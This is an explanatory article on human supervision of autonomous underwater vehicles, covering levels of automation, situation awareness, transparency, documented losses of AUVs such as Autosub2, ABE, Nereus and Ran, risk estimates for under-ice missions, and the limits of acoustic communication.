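# Transparency and situation awareness in the human supervision of deep-sea vehicles and other hazardous autonomous systems

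## Why a deep-sea vehicle needs a supervisor, and what the supervisor needs to know

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an untethered robot that carries out a mission under water without continuous human steering. Oceanographers, navies and survey companies use AUVs to map the seabed, inspect pipelines and cables, and look for wrecks or mines. A human supervisor still sets the goals, follows the vehicle's progress and may call the mission off, but has to rely on what the vehicle transmits and how a screen presents it. Since the 1970s, engineers and psychologists have studied what such a supervisor needs to know and how a machine should convey it. Some of their vocabulary comes from research on undersea machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Much of the rest comes from work on process plants and aircraft, where people also tend to lose track of equipment that normally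 runs itself.

### One dive, from launch to recovery

In November 2026 the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory unveiled *Deep Venture*, an AUV rated to 11,000 metres, which is enough to reach the deepest places in the ocean. Ocean News & Technology's *Deep Venture AUV Reaches Full Ocean Depth In WHOI-JPL Collaboration* (2026) reports that a small team can launch it from many kinds of ship and that it can then operate on its own. It had already dived to about 6,000 metres near Bermuda in June 2026, ahead of a dive by the crewed submersible *Alvin*, to demonstrate how an AUV can scout and map for other vehicles.

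At the start of a survey dive to that depth, the supervisor can generally see almost everything about the vehicle. On deck, engineers load the mission plan, usually a set of parallel lines to follow at a fixed height above the seabed, along with limits on depth, time and battery charge that end the mission early. A cable or short-range radio link delivers every sensor reading, and anyone who doubts a reading can inspect the part. After launch, the vehicle floats for a while with satellite positioning and radio still working, then dives and loses both within a few metres. The supervisor then depends on a slow acoustic link that carries short status messages, and usually on a position that the ship calculates by timing sound pulses.

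The descent takes an hour and forty minutes at one metre per second. The vehicle is too far from the bottom for most of that time to measure its speed over the ground, so its computed position drifts as currents push it sideways. The supervisor can watch the depth increase and can see when the ship's fix differs from the vehicle's own estimate, but can't tell which of them is wrong.

Near the seabed, the vehicle starts its survey lines and records camera and sonar data that nobody on the ship can see. The ship's screen shows the vehicle's position, depth, battery level and perhaps a fault code. If the vehicle leaves its line, it may have steered around a rock or lost its speed measurement, or a thruster may be failing, but the track looks much the same in each case. A fouled camera lens doesn't show up on the screen, so nobody can detect it until someone opens the images on deck.

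At the end of the dive, the vehicle drops a weight or drives itself upward, and it may surface some kilometres from the ship. Satellite positioning and radio work again, and the crew has to find and lift a small object, whatever the sea conditions. The supervisor gets the full log only at this stage. The supervisor has less information during the dive, when something can go wrong and there may still be time to act, than before or after it.

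### Vulnerability, stakes and distance

*The ORCA Hub* (Hastie, Lohan and colleagues, 2018) describes a British programme to develop robots for offshore energy sites, where they work in "remote high stakes, hazardous environments". Hastie and colleagues argue that a supervisor there needs to see plainly what the robots are doing and why. Remoteness, high stakes and hazards make different demands on the supervisor.

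The vehicle is vulnerable in that nobody can reach or repair it. If an AUV's housing floods at 6,000 metres, the vehicle stays there, whereas a delivery robot with a dead motor can wait on the pavement for a technician. Early signs of trouble therefore matter a great deal. A warning that the battery is draining too fast, for example, is mainly useful while enough charge remains for the ascent. The supervisor needs to see trends and margins as well as present values, and to know which emergency actions the vehicle will take by itself.

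High stakes are a separate problem from unreachability, which affects cheap vehicles too. Losing an AUV also means losing the data on board, and a collision can damage the pipeline or cable it is inspecting. Other people may also depend on its results, such as a submersible crew diving to terrain that an AUV has mapped. Still, these risks don't justify aborting at the first doubt, because ship time is expensive and a dive that ends early may not get a second slot. Hastie and colleagues expect that explaining a robot's actions and failed plans will, among other benefits, reduce unnecessary aborts. An alarm alone is not enough for the supervisor to tell harmless oddities from serious ones.

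The supervisor is too far away to check the vehicle's reports by direct observation. An AUV whose computed position has drifted by 300 metres will report that it is exactly on its line when it is 300 metres away. Hastie and colleagues therefore ask for reports on "what the system is actually doing (not what it thinks it's doing)". This is difficult because the vehicle's own sensors usually supply both versions, and only an independent source, such as the ship's acoustic fix, allows a comparison. Good presentation can partly compensate for the distance. Verplank, in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, proposed laying a "predictor" over the pictures that arrive slowly from a submersible. In simulation, this gave people good control in conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible.

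### Supervisory control and its ten levels

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), written at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, reviews the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors. It emphasizes supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine handles the moment-to-moment control.

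A manipulator arm in the same laboratory shows how this works. To get a nut off a bolt, the person moves the arm to the nut, records the position and enters a short program to grip the nut, turn it half a revolution and pull gently along the bolt. If the pull meets more than a set force, the nut is still on the thread, and the arm goes back and turns it again. If it meets less, the nut is free and control returns to the person. The person supplies the goal, the starting point and the test for success, and the computer does the tedious part. The person can interrupt it at any time with a stop button or a tug on the control handle. But the handle does not move with the arm while the computer is working, so the two have to be realigned before hand control can resume. A supervisor's knowledge of a vehicle can similarly stop matching the vehicle's actual state.

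At the time, people tended to think of a system as either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank proposed their scale of levels to counter that idea, as Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recalls. The familiar wording is a revision from 2000 by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) summarises. In plain words it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
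|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
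| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The 1978 text differed in places. At its lowest level, as *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) paraphrases it, the computer already carried out what the person had decided.

Up to level 6, the levels differ in who makes the choice and whether the person can stop it. From level 7 upward the computer always acts on its own, and the levels differ mainly in how the person finds out. If an AUV swerves around an obstacle at level 7, it always sends a message afterward, so the supervisor can connect the bend in the track with its cause. At level 8 it reports the swerve only on request, which helps only a supervisor who already suspects something. At level 9 the software selects which events to report, following a rule its designers wrote, perhaps months earlier. If no message arrives, the supervisor cannot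 easily tell whether nothing happened, something happened that fell below the reporting threshold, or the link failed. At level 10 the wording does not quite rule out a message, but the supervisor cannot rely on getting one and may not learn of the swerve until the log is available.

A real mission uses different levels for different tasks. Steering belongs near the top of the scale because supervisors don't want a message for every fin movement. A decision to abandon the survey surely belongs at level 7, even on the poorest communication link.

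The scale has drawn steady criticism. Some critics complained that it gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan's book replies that the original scale was never meant to. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* makes the more basic objection that a single line from human control to computer control implies that more of one must mean less of the other, whereas a designer can aim for a high degree of both. Deep-sea vehicles partly support this objection. An AUV can do all its own steering while its supervisor stays in charge, provided that the right reports arrive and an abort command works. Without those reports, the supervisor has very little control, even though the level of steering automation is the same.

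### Situation awareness and how to measure it

Reports help only if they give the supervisor a correct picture of what is going on. The standard term for this is situation awareness. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, uses the definition that human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave in 1988. Its three levels, which are unrelated to the ten levels of automation, are perceiving the elements of a situation "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

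Suppose a vehicle has 20 lines to survey. The plan allows 3 per cent of the battery's charge for each line, and the vehicle must keep 25 per cent for the ascent and a reserve. It starts the first line with 90 per cent, and after ten lines the screen shows 50. Perception is reading that number correctly. Comprehension is realising that it should be 60, that each line is using 4 per cent, and that a stronger current than forecast is the likely reason. Projection is working out that six more lines will bring the charge down to 26 per cent and a seventh would take it below 25, so the vehicle will start for the surface with four lines undone. A supervisor who works this out after line ten can choose which four to give up, instead of finding out when the vehicle begins to rise. A better screen would show the planned charge beside the actual one and mark the survey line on which the charge will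 fall below 25 per cent.

Researchers cannot rely on supervisors to judge their own situation awareness accurately. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. It also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 per cent believed that autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent reported increased complacency.

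A common objective measure is the freeze probe. The experimenter stops a simulated mission without warning, blanks the screens and asks the participant questions before resuming. The questions might cover how deep the vehicle is (perception), why it has slowed down (comprehension) and whether it will finish the current line before the charge reaches the reserve (projection). The experimenter can score each of these separately by checking the answers against the simulator's data. However, the interruptions may disturb the task, and participants who expect questions may memorise figures that they would otherwise look up. Blanking the screens also means that the probe tests memory, whereas a supervisor at work can check the depth whenever it matters. The method works only in a simulator, because a vehicle at sea cannot be frozen.

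### Showing and explaining

Situation awareness is a state of the person, which designers can support with transparency and explanations. Transparency means making visible what a system perceives, is doing, intends and expects. An explanation is an account of why the system did, did not do, or would do something. The National Academies distinguish the two by time, with a transparent display helping people understand the system's actions as they happen and an explanation giving the reasoning behind them afterwards. Endsley's webinar *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* adds that transparency should also cover what happens next. For the swerving AUV, a transparent display might read "Avoiding an obstacle, back on line 12 in four minutes." An explanation would add that the forward sonar had picked up a strong echo at 30 metres and that the seabed rose too steeply on the other side.

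Hastie and colleagues want a supervisor to be able to ask a robot why it did something, what it is doing, what it senses, and what would happen if it did something else. Present activity and sensing are matters of transparency, and the reasons for a past action are a matter of explanation. The question about an alternative plan doesn't fit this division by time well, because answering it requires reasoning about a future that may never happen. It is arguably the question a supervisor most needs answered before overriding a vehicle.

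Explanations that arrive after the event still matter because they shape the supervisor's mental model, a working idea of how a system functions and what it will do. As Endsley describes it, a mental model directs attention to the relevant information and lets the person combine it into comprehension and projection. Suppose a supervisor has learned at a debriefing that the AUV climbs whenever its sonar loses the seabed. On the next dive, a climbing depth trace may be all the information the supervisor needs. A colleague who believes that the vehicle surfaces after every fault will read the same trace as the end of the mission and may send the crew on deck unnecessarily. Endsley cites 2021 work by Druce and colleagues, who found that people are prone to highly inaccurate mental models of AI systems and that these models are very resistant to correction. Software that keeps learning adds to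 the problem, because a mental model that was correct last season may be wrong now.

An explanation also has to suit its recipient. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel's *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a seminar report, defines a representation of information E as an explanation of X for a target group G if and only if any representative member of G who processes E comes to understand X. The report's example is a car navigation system that leaves the motorway and rejoins it at the next opportunity. An engineer can find the reason, an accident on the stretch in between, in the log of traffic messages. The log would not explain the detour to most drivers, but a symbol on the map would. Similarly, a table of thruster currents might explain an abort to the AUV's builder but not to the survey's client. The definition leaves the nature of understanding to psychologists,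 but it requires anyone who calls a system explainable to specify the target group.

How much of this a supervisor can use during a mission depends on the time available. The National Academies committee thought that in fast, busy operations, people will decide mainly from the display, and explanations will mostly improve their mental models for later. With more time, it thought, both can affect the decision. The committee also reported that researchers disagree about real-time transparency. Some want more of it because learning systems change faster than people's mental models do. Others doubt that overloaded people can take in the information and would rather provide it in briefings and debriefings. A deep survey falls between the fast and slow cases, because the supervisor has ample time to read explanations for hours, but then what happens in a few minutes may determine whether the vehicle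 is lost.

### The ironies of automation

A good display is of little use to a supervisor who is inattentive or out of practice, and automation tends to produce such supervisors. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the classic case for this in process plants. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

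Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, but after a long period of only monitoring, the same person may set it oscillating. Knowledge fades too, because people best retrieve what they use often. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have time to do this. Because the alarm comes when the process is behaving abnormally, the operator also needs more skill than usual, at a time when that skill has faded.

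People are also poor at monitoring. Vigilance studies had shown by 1950 that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The problem is more serious when the computer is used because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an impossible task, since the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

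Automatic control can also "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so. An AUV that is slowly taking on water could hold its depth for hours by pitching up and increasing thrust, and a supervisor watching the depth would see a steady line. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". This suggests that an AUV's display should show the control effort needed to hold a value steady, as well as the value.

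As automation improves, supervisors have to intervene less often, so they are less practised and less informed when a failure occurs. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. But training has a limit, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

A supervisor is out of the loop when they have lost track of an automated process and are slow or unable to take over. Endsley describes this problem as an "automation conundrum": as designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to be aware of critical information and able to take control. She cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had great difficulty understanding the automation and working with it. This count shows that the problem is real but not how common it is, because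 it leaves out the flights on which automation prevented an accident and those on which the pilots took over without trouble. The effect may also not be general, since Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, describe a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real-life observations.

One way to keep people in the loop is to automate less, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation for this purpose. This approach is of limited use at 6,000 metres, because a vehicle cannot wait for a person's approval before it avoids a rock. Transparency looks more promising there, and the National Academies cite a review of 15 studies that found significant support for its benefits against out-of-the-loop problems. Both remedies treat the person as the part of the system that needs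 support. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) disputes that view and calls the variability of human performance an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual remedies would work. Bainbridge partly anticipated this argument, noting that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to fill in the gaps.

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to AUVs. Nobody steers one by hand at 6,000 metres, so the loss of manual skill hardly matters. The supervisor intervenes through a few commands, such as skipping a line or coming up early, and needs to know the vehicle and its present state well enough to choose among them. Bainbridge also observed that where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to automate the shutdown. An AUV in open water can do something close to this by dropping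 a weight and floating to the surface, but under an ice shelf the same action pins it against the ice, where no ship can pick it up.

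## Vehicles lost under ice and in deep trenches

An AUV that drops its weight under an ice shelf is lost. The British research vehicle Autosub2 may have been lost this way when it disappeared in February 2005 under the Fimbulisen, a floating ice shelf in Antarctica. Three later losses are also well documented, those of the Autonomous Benthic Explorer (ABE) off Chile in 2010, Nereus in the Kermadec Trench off New Zealand in 2014, and Ran under another Antarctic ice shelf in 2024. In all four cases, better status information or an explanation of what the vehicle was doing would have let somebody save it only if a sign of trouble could have reached people in time for them to do something useful.

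### Trapped under ice shelves

Autosub2 became trapped on its second mission under the Fimbulisen, beneath 250 metres of ice and some 15 kilometres in from the shelf's seaward edge (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007, *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*). A homing beacon pinpointed the vehicle, as the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action* recounts, but the team had no chance of getting it out. A tethered robot might reach an AUV within a few hundred metres of the ice front. Further in, the remaining option is to drill through the ice with hot water, which Griffiths and Trembanis describe as very costly and logistically complex.

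The board of inquiry therefore had no wreck to examine. It estimated how likely various failures were and concluded that an abort command and a loss of power were equally likely to have caused the loss (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). If the cause was an abort and the vehicle rose until it met the ice, a last message giving the reason would have answered the inquiry's main question but would not have freed the vehicle. People already had its position, the most useful fact for a rescue, and could do nothing with it. Only a warning before the AUV went under the shelf would have left them a choice. Because the fault is unknown, we don't know whether such a warning was possible.

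A vehicle can also respond to a fault by staying where it is. In 1996 the AUV Theseus, returning from a 175-kilometre run under Arctic ice, failed to home on a beacon, and its fault control parked it under the ice (Marine Technology Magazine, 2016). Parking gives people time to intervene, but only if their commands can reach the vehicle.

Ran, the University of Gothenburg's seven-metre AUV, left even less evidence of what happened to it. It had a good record under ice, having travelled more than 1,000 kilometres over 27 days beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in 2022, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. It returned in January 2024 aboard the South Korean icebreaker *Araon*. The team programmed each route in advance and had no continuous contact with the vehicle during a dive. To limit the risk, they began with missions near the seabed and outside the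 ice, then worked up to measurements close to the underside of the ice.

Ran did not appear at the rendezvous point on the last planned dive. This was the first sign of trouble, and by then the crew could only search. They interrupted the icebreaker's voyage home and looked for the vehicle with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones. In the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, the project leader, Anna Wåhlin, compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack "without even knowing where the haystack is". She suspects that the vehicle ran into trouble and that something then prevented it from getting out. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration (ITGC) names Dotson as the target of the dive and dates the loss to the first weekend of February. That date must be wrong, because the university's announcement, reprinted as *Underwater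 unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024), is dated 31 January.

It is still unclear whether more information could have saved Ran. A beacon would have narrowed the search, but the loss of Autosub2 shows that knowing a vehicle's position deep under an ice shelf may not help recover it. Messages from Ran during the dive could have helped only if it could still move and a command could reach it through the same water. *Towards an online risk model for autonomous marine systems (AMS)* (2022) assumes that few or no people are directly involved in such operations, and uses an under-ice AUV as its example of a vehicle that would assess its own risk on board.

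The university expects a replacement, Ran II, in the winter of 2026/27, according to its announcement *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. Its engineers will have to prepare the new vehicle for the same work without knowing why Ran was lost.

### Implosions in deep water

Nereus had a far better link than either of the vehicles under ice. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) built it to work autonomously or under remote control, and on its last expedition pilots steered it over a light fibre-optic tether. On dive 76 it spent more than six hours at 9,990 metres, filming and collecting sediment and animals, while five cameras sent live pictures to the ship. According to a log of the dive from UNOLS, the body that coordinates the US academic research fleet, Nereus was just lifting off the seabed at 13:02 GMT on 9 May 2014 to travel to a lander 343 metres away. The log records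 that the ship lost contact and received the last acoustic message in the same minute.

The people in the control room were disappointed but not alarmed. According to WHOI's *FAQ* (2014), the screens had gone black at the end of every one of the expedition's 14 dives, normally because the team cut the fibre to begin the ascent and sometimes because it broke by accident. The team switched to the acoustic link and sent abort codes many times but got no reply. They still expected the vehicle to return, because automatic releases would drop its weights after 30 minutes and again after six hours. Lookouts watched the sea until 01:46 GMT, nearly 13 hours after the loss of contact, when white fragments floated past the ship. *R.I.P. Nereus* (Pratt, 2014) reports that the debris pointed to the implosion of one or more ceramic buoyancy spheres.

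At about the time contact ended, a team member below decks heard two loud, reverberating sounds, followed by five to ten seconds of popping. Nobody logged the sounds, and they came to light only after the debris was found. Reporting them to the control room immediately might have shortened the wait by half a day, but it could not have saved Nereus. The pilots had live video and a working command channel until the last minute, and the log records no warning. Any information that could have prevented the loss would have been about the condition of the spheres before launch. An outline for the failure analysis, which UNOLS published with the log, includes recommendations on procedures for ceramic housings.

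ABE probably failed in a similar way, though the evidence is weaker. On 5 March 2010 it began its 222nd dive, to home in on a hydrothermal vent and photograph it. The ship followed it by acoustic tracking alone. ABE reached the seabed at about 3,000 metres, released its descent weights and levelled off to check its ballast, but then the ship received no more signals from either of the vehicle's two transponders, according to WHOI's *Pioneering Deep-Sea Robot Lost at Sea* (2010).

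The team noticed the problem at once, according to *Requiem Explorator* (Stanway, 2010). They turned up the receiver, checked the wiring and tested the seabed beacons from the ship, and found everything working. They sent abort signals to both transponders, each of which had its own battery in a separate glass ball. Someone suggested that ABE was stuck under an overhang, as had happened several times before, so the ship waited until after a timer should have made the vehicle back out. A final timer, also with its own batteries, should have released the weights about an hour after the planned end of the mission. The team worked out how far ABE might drift on the way up and listened for its radio beacon, but heard only static.

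The ABE team took this silence as evidence of an implosion, because so many independent safety systems were very unlikely to fail together unless a single event destroyed them all. One of ABE's 17-inch glass buoyancy spheres would release almost a megajoule if it imploded at that depth, probably enough to set off the rest. But people on a ship usually hear and feel an implosion of that size through the hull, and nobody on the *Melville* had noticed anything. *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems* warns that users may accept the first hypothesis they consider when contact is lost. It proposes a probability tree for comparing causes, based on two investigations and failure data from 205 glider operations. The ABE team had worked through the alternatives, and if they were right about the implosion, no status message would have helped.

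The people tracking ABE considered silence abnormal within minutes, while to the Nereus team it looked like the usual end of a dive, and Ran's team expected silence until the rendezvous. To tell a lost vehicle from a healthy one, a supervisor needs to know in advance which silences are normal and how long they should last.

### Runaways that people stopped

Recovered vehicles give better evidence that information can save an AUV. Griffiths and Trembanis list the faults of Autosub3, the successor to Autosub2, from trials and scientific missions that began in July 2005. On mission 387 its homing system failed and the vehicle headed off in an uncontrolled direction, and the team stopped it with an acoustic command. On mission 389 it went into homing mode just before a dive and headed north. Another acoustic command stopped it, which took some luck. The ship could catch up because its acoustic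 equipment happened to be set up in a way that allowed 9 knots instead of 6.

Both incidents pass the test because the vehicle was still within range, people could see that it was going the wrong way, and the command worked. The ship could not have followed the vehicle under an ice shelf.

In a later accident in the Celtic Sea, a faulty navigation sensor sent Autosub3 in the wrong direction, and it hit the seabed and became entangled in a discarded fishing net. Its emergency beacon gave an estimated position, and another ship recovered it a few weeks later, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3*. Similar position information had not helped with Autosub2, because nobody could reach the location.

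The operators ended mission 398 early because they believed that the AUV was missing its waypoints. The vehicle was following its plan, but a couple of the waypoints had the wrong coordinates. A display showing where the vehicle was heading, and which waypoint it had taken from the plan, might have exposed the mistake. This is the clearest case in the Autosub3 list where an explanation might have helped, although a day's work was at stake rather than the vehicle.

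### Putting a number on the risk

AUV loss rates depend heavily on the type of vehicle and where it goes. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis, 2008) collects the figures that were available. Eight of the first ten Seagliders, an early type of underwater glider, were lost, but only two of the next twelve had been lost by September 2005. The manufacturer Hydroid had made some 150 AUVs by 2007, and none was thought to be lost once one that had been missing for ten months had turned up. At that time only two AUVs had attempted missions under an ice shelf. One was lost on its first such mission and the other, Autosub2, on its second.

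Such counts are too small to predict the fate of one vehicle on one expedition. Brito and colleagues therefore used Autosub3's fault history and asked ten AUV experts from outside the UK how likely each of 63 faults would be to cause a loss in four environments. Their main estimates come from the eight experts who answered this question directly. The experts also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. If expert *i* gives a probability *p*ᵢ with confidence *w*ᵢ, the pooled estimate is

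Σ*w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ,

so that a confident answer counts for more. The runaway on mission 387 shows how much the surroundings matter:

| Environment | Median pooled estimate, all faults | Pooled estimate, mission 387 runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 1.8% | 2% |
| Coastal water | 2.1% | 5% |
| Sea ice | 8.8% | 15% |
| Ice shelf | 17% | 48% |

The experts' estimates of the chance of loss for this runaway under an ice shelf ranged from 1 to 90 per cent, partly because they made different assumptions about supervision. For mission 385, when Autosub3 headed off course, one expert put the chance of loss in open water at 80 per cent, assuming that the vehicle was 15 kilometres into its mission and that its monitoring had also failed. Another put it at 0.5 per cent. Brito and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to whether the experts thought backup systems were still available to track the vehicle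 and order it to the surface.

To get from single faults to whole missions, the study plotted the chance of survival against distance travelled. At each distance *r*ᵢ where a fault occurred, the survival estimate shrinks by a factor of

1 − *P*(*e*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ,

where *P*(*e*ᵢ) is the pooled probability that the fault causes a loss and *n*ᵢ is the number of missions still at risk at that distance. For example, a fault rated at 0.3, with 30 missions at risk, multiplies the chance of survival by 0.99. The resulting curve under an ice shelf falls steeply at first and then flattens, because many faults appear early. This suggests letting a vehicle run for some distance in open water, where people can watch it and recover it, before sending it under the ice. If *F* is the cumulative probability of loss with distance, a vehicle that has survived to distance *y* has a probability of loss before distance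 *x* of

[*F*(*x*) − *F*(*y*)] / [1 − *F*(*y*)].

The team applied this to an Antarctic campaign planned for early 2009. The most ambitious plan had nine missions of 120 or 180 kilometres under fast ice (sea ice attached to the land), the Pine Island Glacier ice shelf, or both. The chance of losing Autosub3 during the campaign was 72 per cent based on the more optimistic experts' judgements and 97 per cent based on the pessimists'. The person responsible for the vehicle was prepared to accept a 23 per cent chance of loss. Repairs, successful earlier runs and 25 kilometres of monitored running before each mission lowered the optimists' figure to 39 per cent, and extending the monitored distance to 48 kilometres lowered it to 23 per cent.

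Those last two figures leave out the pessimists and assume that the team can rescue the vehicle after any failure during the monitored stretch. The exact distance is also less impressive than it looks, because the team chose it to meet the limit. But the calculation gives a rough estimate of how much supervision helps, and all of that benefit comes from watching the vehicle where people can still reach it.

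### Where human error comes in

The inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 considered it unlikely that the people running the mission caused the fault. Its root-cause analysis gave a 52 per cent chance that the fault arose in manufacture or assembly, 25 per cent in maintenance, 14 per cent in design, 7 per cent in operations and 1 per cent in external factors. A group had to agree on each of these judgements, a method that Brito and colleagues note is open to groupthink. Human error is still possible, because people assemble and maintain vehicles, but on these figures the decisive mistake, if there was one, probably happened before launch. Strutt reports that the development team followed sound engineering practice but had no formal procedures for assessing reliability or technical risk, which the board considered a major management weakness.

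Autosub3's faults were similar. Engineers traced one aborted mission to badly crimped connections in the wiring. On another, someone had configured an upward-looking sonar as a downward-looking one, so the vehicle measured its speed relative to the sea surface and its navigation was wrong by a factor of 1.5. On a third, the software could not estimate the current because its settings required 15 minutes between position fixes and each leg lasted only ten minutes. A supervisor on the ship can't repair wiring in the vehicle, but might well notice a wrong setting during the first few kilometres if the display shows it.

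Thieme and Utne (2017), in *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*, built a Bayesian network to model the people and the vehicle together. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each factor has a few possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state given the states of the factors that influence it. The final factor in this network is whether the operators and the vehicle collaborate adequately. For a small REMUS 100 AUV at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the network gave a 28.5 per cent probability that they do not. The network covers only one part of the risk to a mission, so this figure is not the probability of losing the vehicle.

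Thieme and Utne then changed one factor at a time. The probability of adequate collaboration fell by more than 25 percentage points when the autonomous functions were at their least reliable, or when the vehicle was least able to assess its own situation. The best operator training raised it by 5.8 points, and the most operator experience raised it by 5.3. Interface design, false alarms and message delays made little difference.

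This result, which suggests that better displays hardly matter, depends heavily on the inputs. For a vehicle this autonomous, Thieme and Utne gave its own functions 65 per cent of the weight and the operators 35, and they acknowledge that no comprehensive data exist for deriving such weights. With these weights, going from low to high operator performance can raise the probability of adequate collaboration by at most 31 percentage points, compared with 58 for the autonomous functions. Interface design influences the operators only through several other factors, so its effect was bound to be small. The ratings of training and interface design came from two operators, after only 12 missions at the laboratory. An aborted mission might have provided a check on the network, but nobody had documented the circumstances. Thieme and Utne call for simulator experiments and better incident records to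 replace the assumptions.

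## Status messages sent by sound through water

Nereus could send live video from 9,990 metres because a glass fibre connected it to the ship. An untethered AUV can communicate only by sound, and its messages carry little data, arrive late and are often lost. These limits determine most of what a supervisor can know during a dive, so designers have to choose carefully what each message contains.

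### Why vehicles use sound

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave passing through it drives electric currents that drain its energy. Engineers describe the effect by the skin depth, the distance over which the wave's amplitude falls to 37 per cent. Seawater typically has a conductivity of 4 siemens per metre, according to Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*. At that value the skin depth in metres is roughly

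250 / √*f*,

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. At 10 kilohertz, which is very low for radio, it is 2.5 metres, and after 25 metres less than a ten-thousandth of the amplitude remains. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, accordingly gives very low frequency radio a reach of a few tens of metres. Wi-Fi uses far higher frequencies and fades within centimetres. Frequencies of 3 to 30 hertz do penetrate the deep ocean, but they need enormous antennas and carry only a few bits per minute.

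Light can carry over a gigabit per second across 100 metres in the best conditions, but Omeke and colleagues put its usual range in the ocean at 10 to 20 metres. Sound travels much further. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026) reports a range of tens of kilometres for acoustic links and a typical rate of 1 to 10 kilobits per second. An acoustic link can't combine the longest range with the highest data rate, because water absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones. Long links therefore have to use low frequencies, which carry less data.

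Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in water, so a message from 6,000 metres down takes 4 seconds to reach a ship directly above, and a question and its answer take at least 8. That delay is too long for steering by joystick but matters little when a supervisor is deciding whether to skip a survey line. The equipment adds its own delay. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial off La Spezia, Italy, in November 2025. The measured delay between two AUVs that had dived 960 metres apart was about 1.5 seconds, of which the sound's travel time accounted for only 0.64 seconds.

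The low data rate is a much tighter limit. The table compares two rates, ignoring lost messages and overhead. The faster, 13.9 kilobits per second, comes from a modem (a device that turns data into sound and back) described in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018). That modem was set to a maximum range of 3,500 metres, so it would not have reached a ship from 6,000 metres. The slower, 80 bits per second, is at the low end of usual data rates according to *Introducing uwacomm*, a guide to a message-coding library.

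| Message | Size | At 13.9 kbit/s | At 80 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-megabyte image | 8,000,000 bits | 9.6 minutes | 27.8 hours |
| 100-character sentence | 800 bits | 0.06 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Coded status report | 72 bits | 0.005 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

The slow column is realistic. The fleet of small research AUVs in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (Durrant, Meyers and colleagues, 2025) gets 30 bytes through every 4 seconds, or 60 bits per second shared by all its vehicles.

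Many messages never arrive. Echoes from the surface and the seabed overlap with the direct signal, and ships, breaking waves and snapping shrimp add noise. At La Spezia one AUV sent another 100 packets of 64 bytes, then both moved to the depth where sound travelled slowest, which should trap the signal and carry it further, and the first AUV sent 100 more:

| Initial distance | Packets received at the original depths | Packets received at the "optimal" depth |
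|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 98 | 59 |
| 265 m | 78 | 35 |
| 960 m | 9 | 15 |
| 1,030 m | 15 | 17 |

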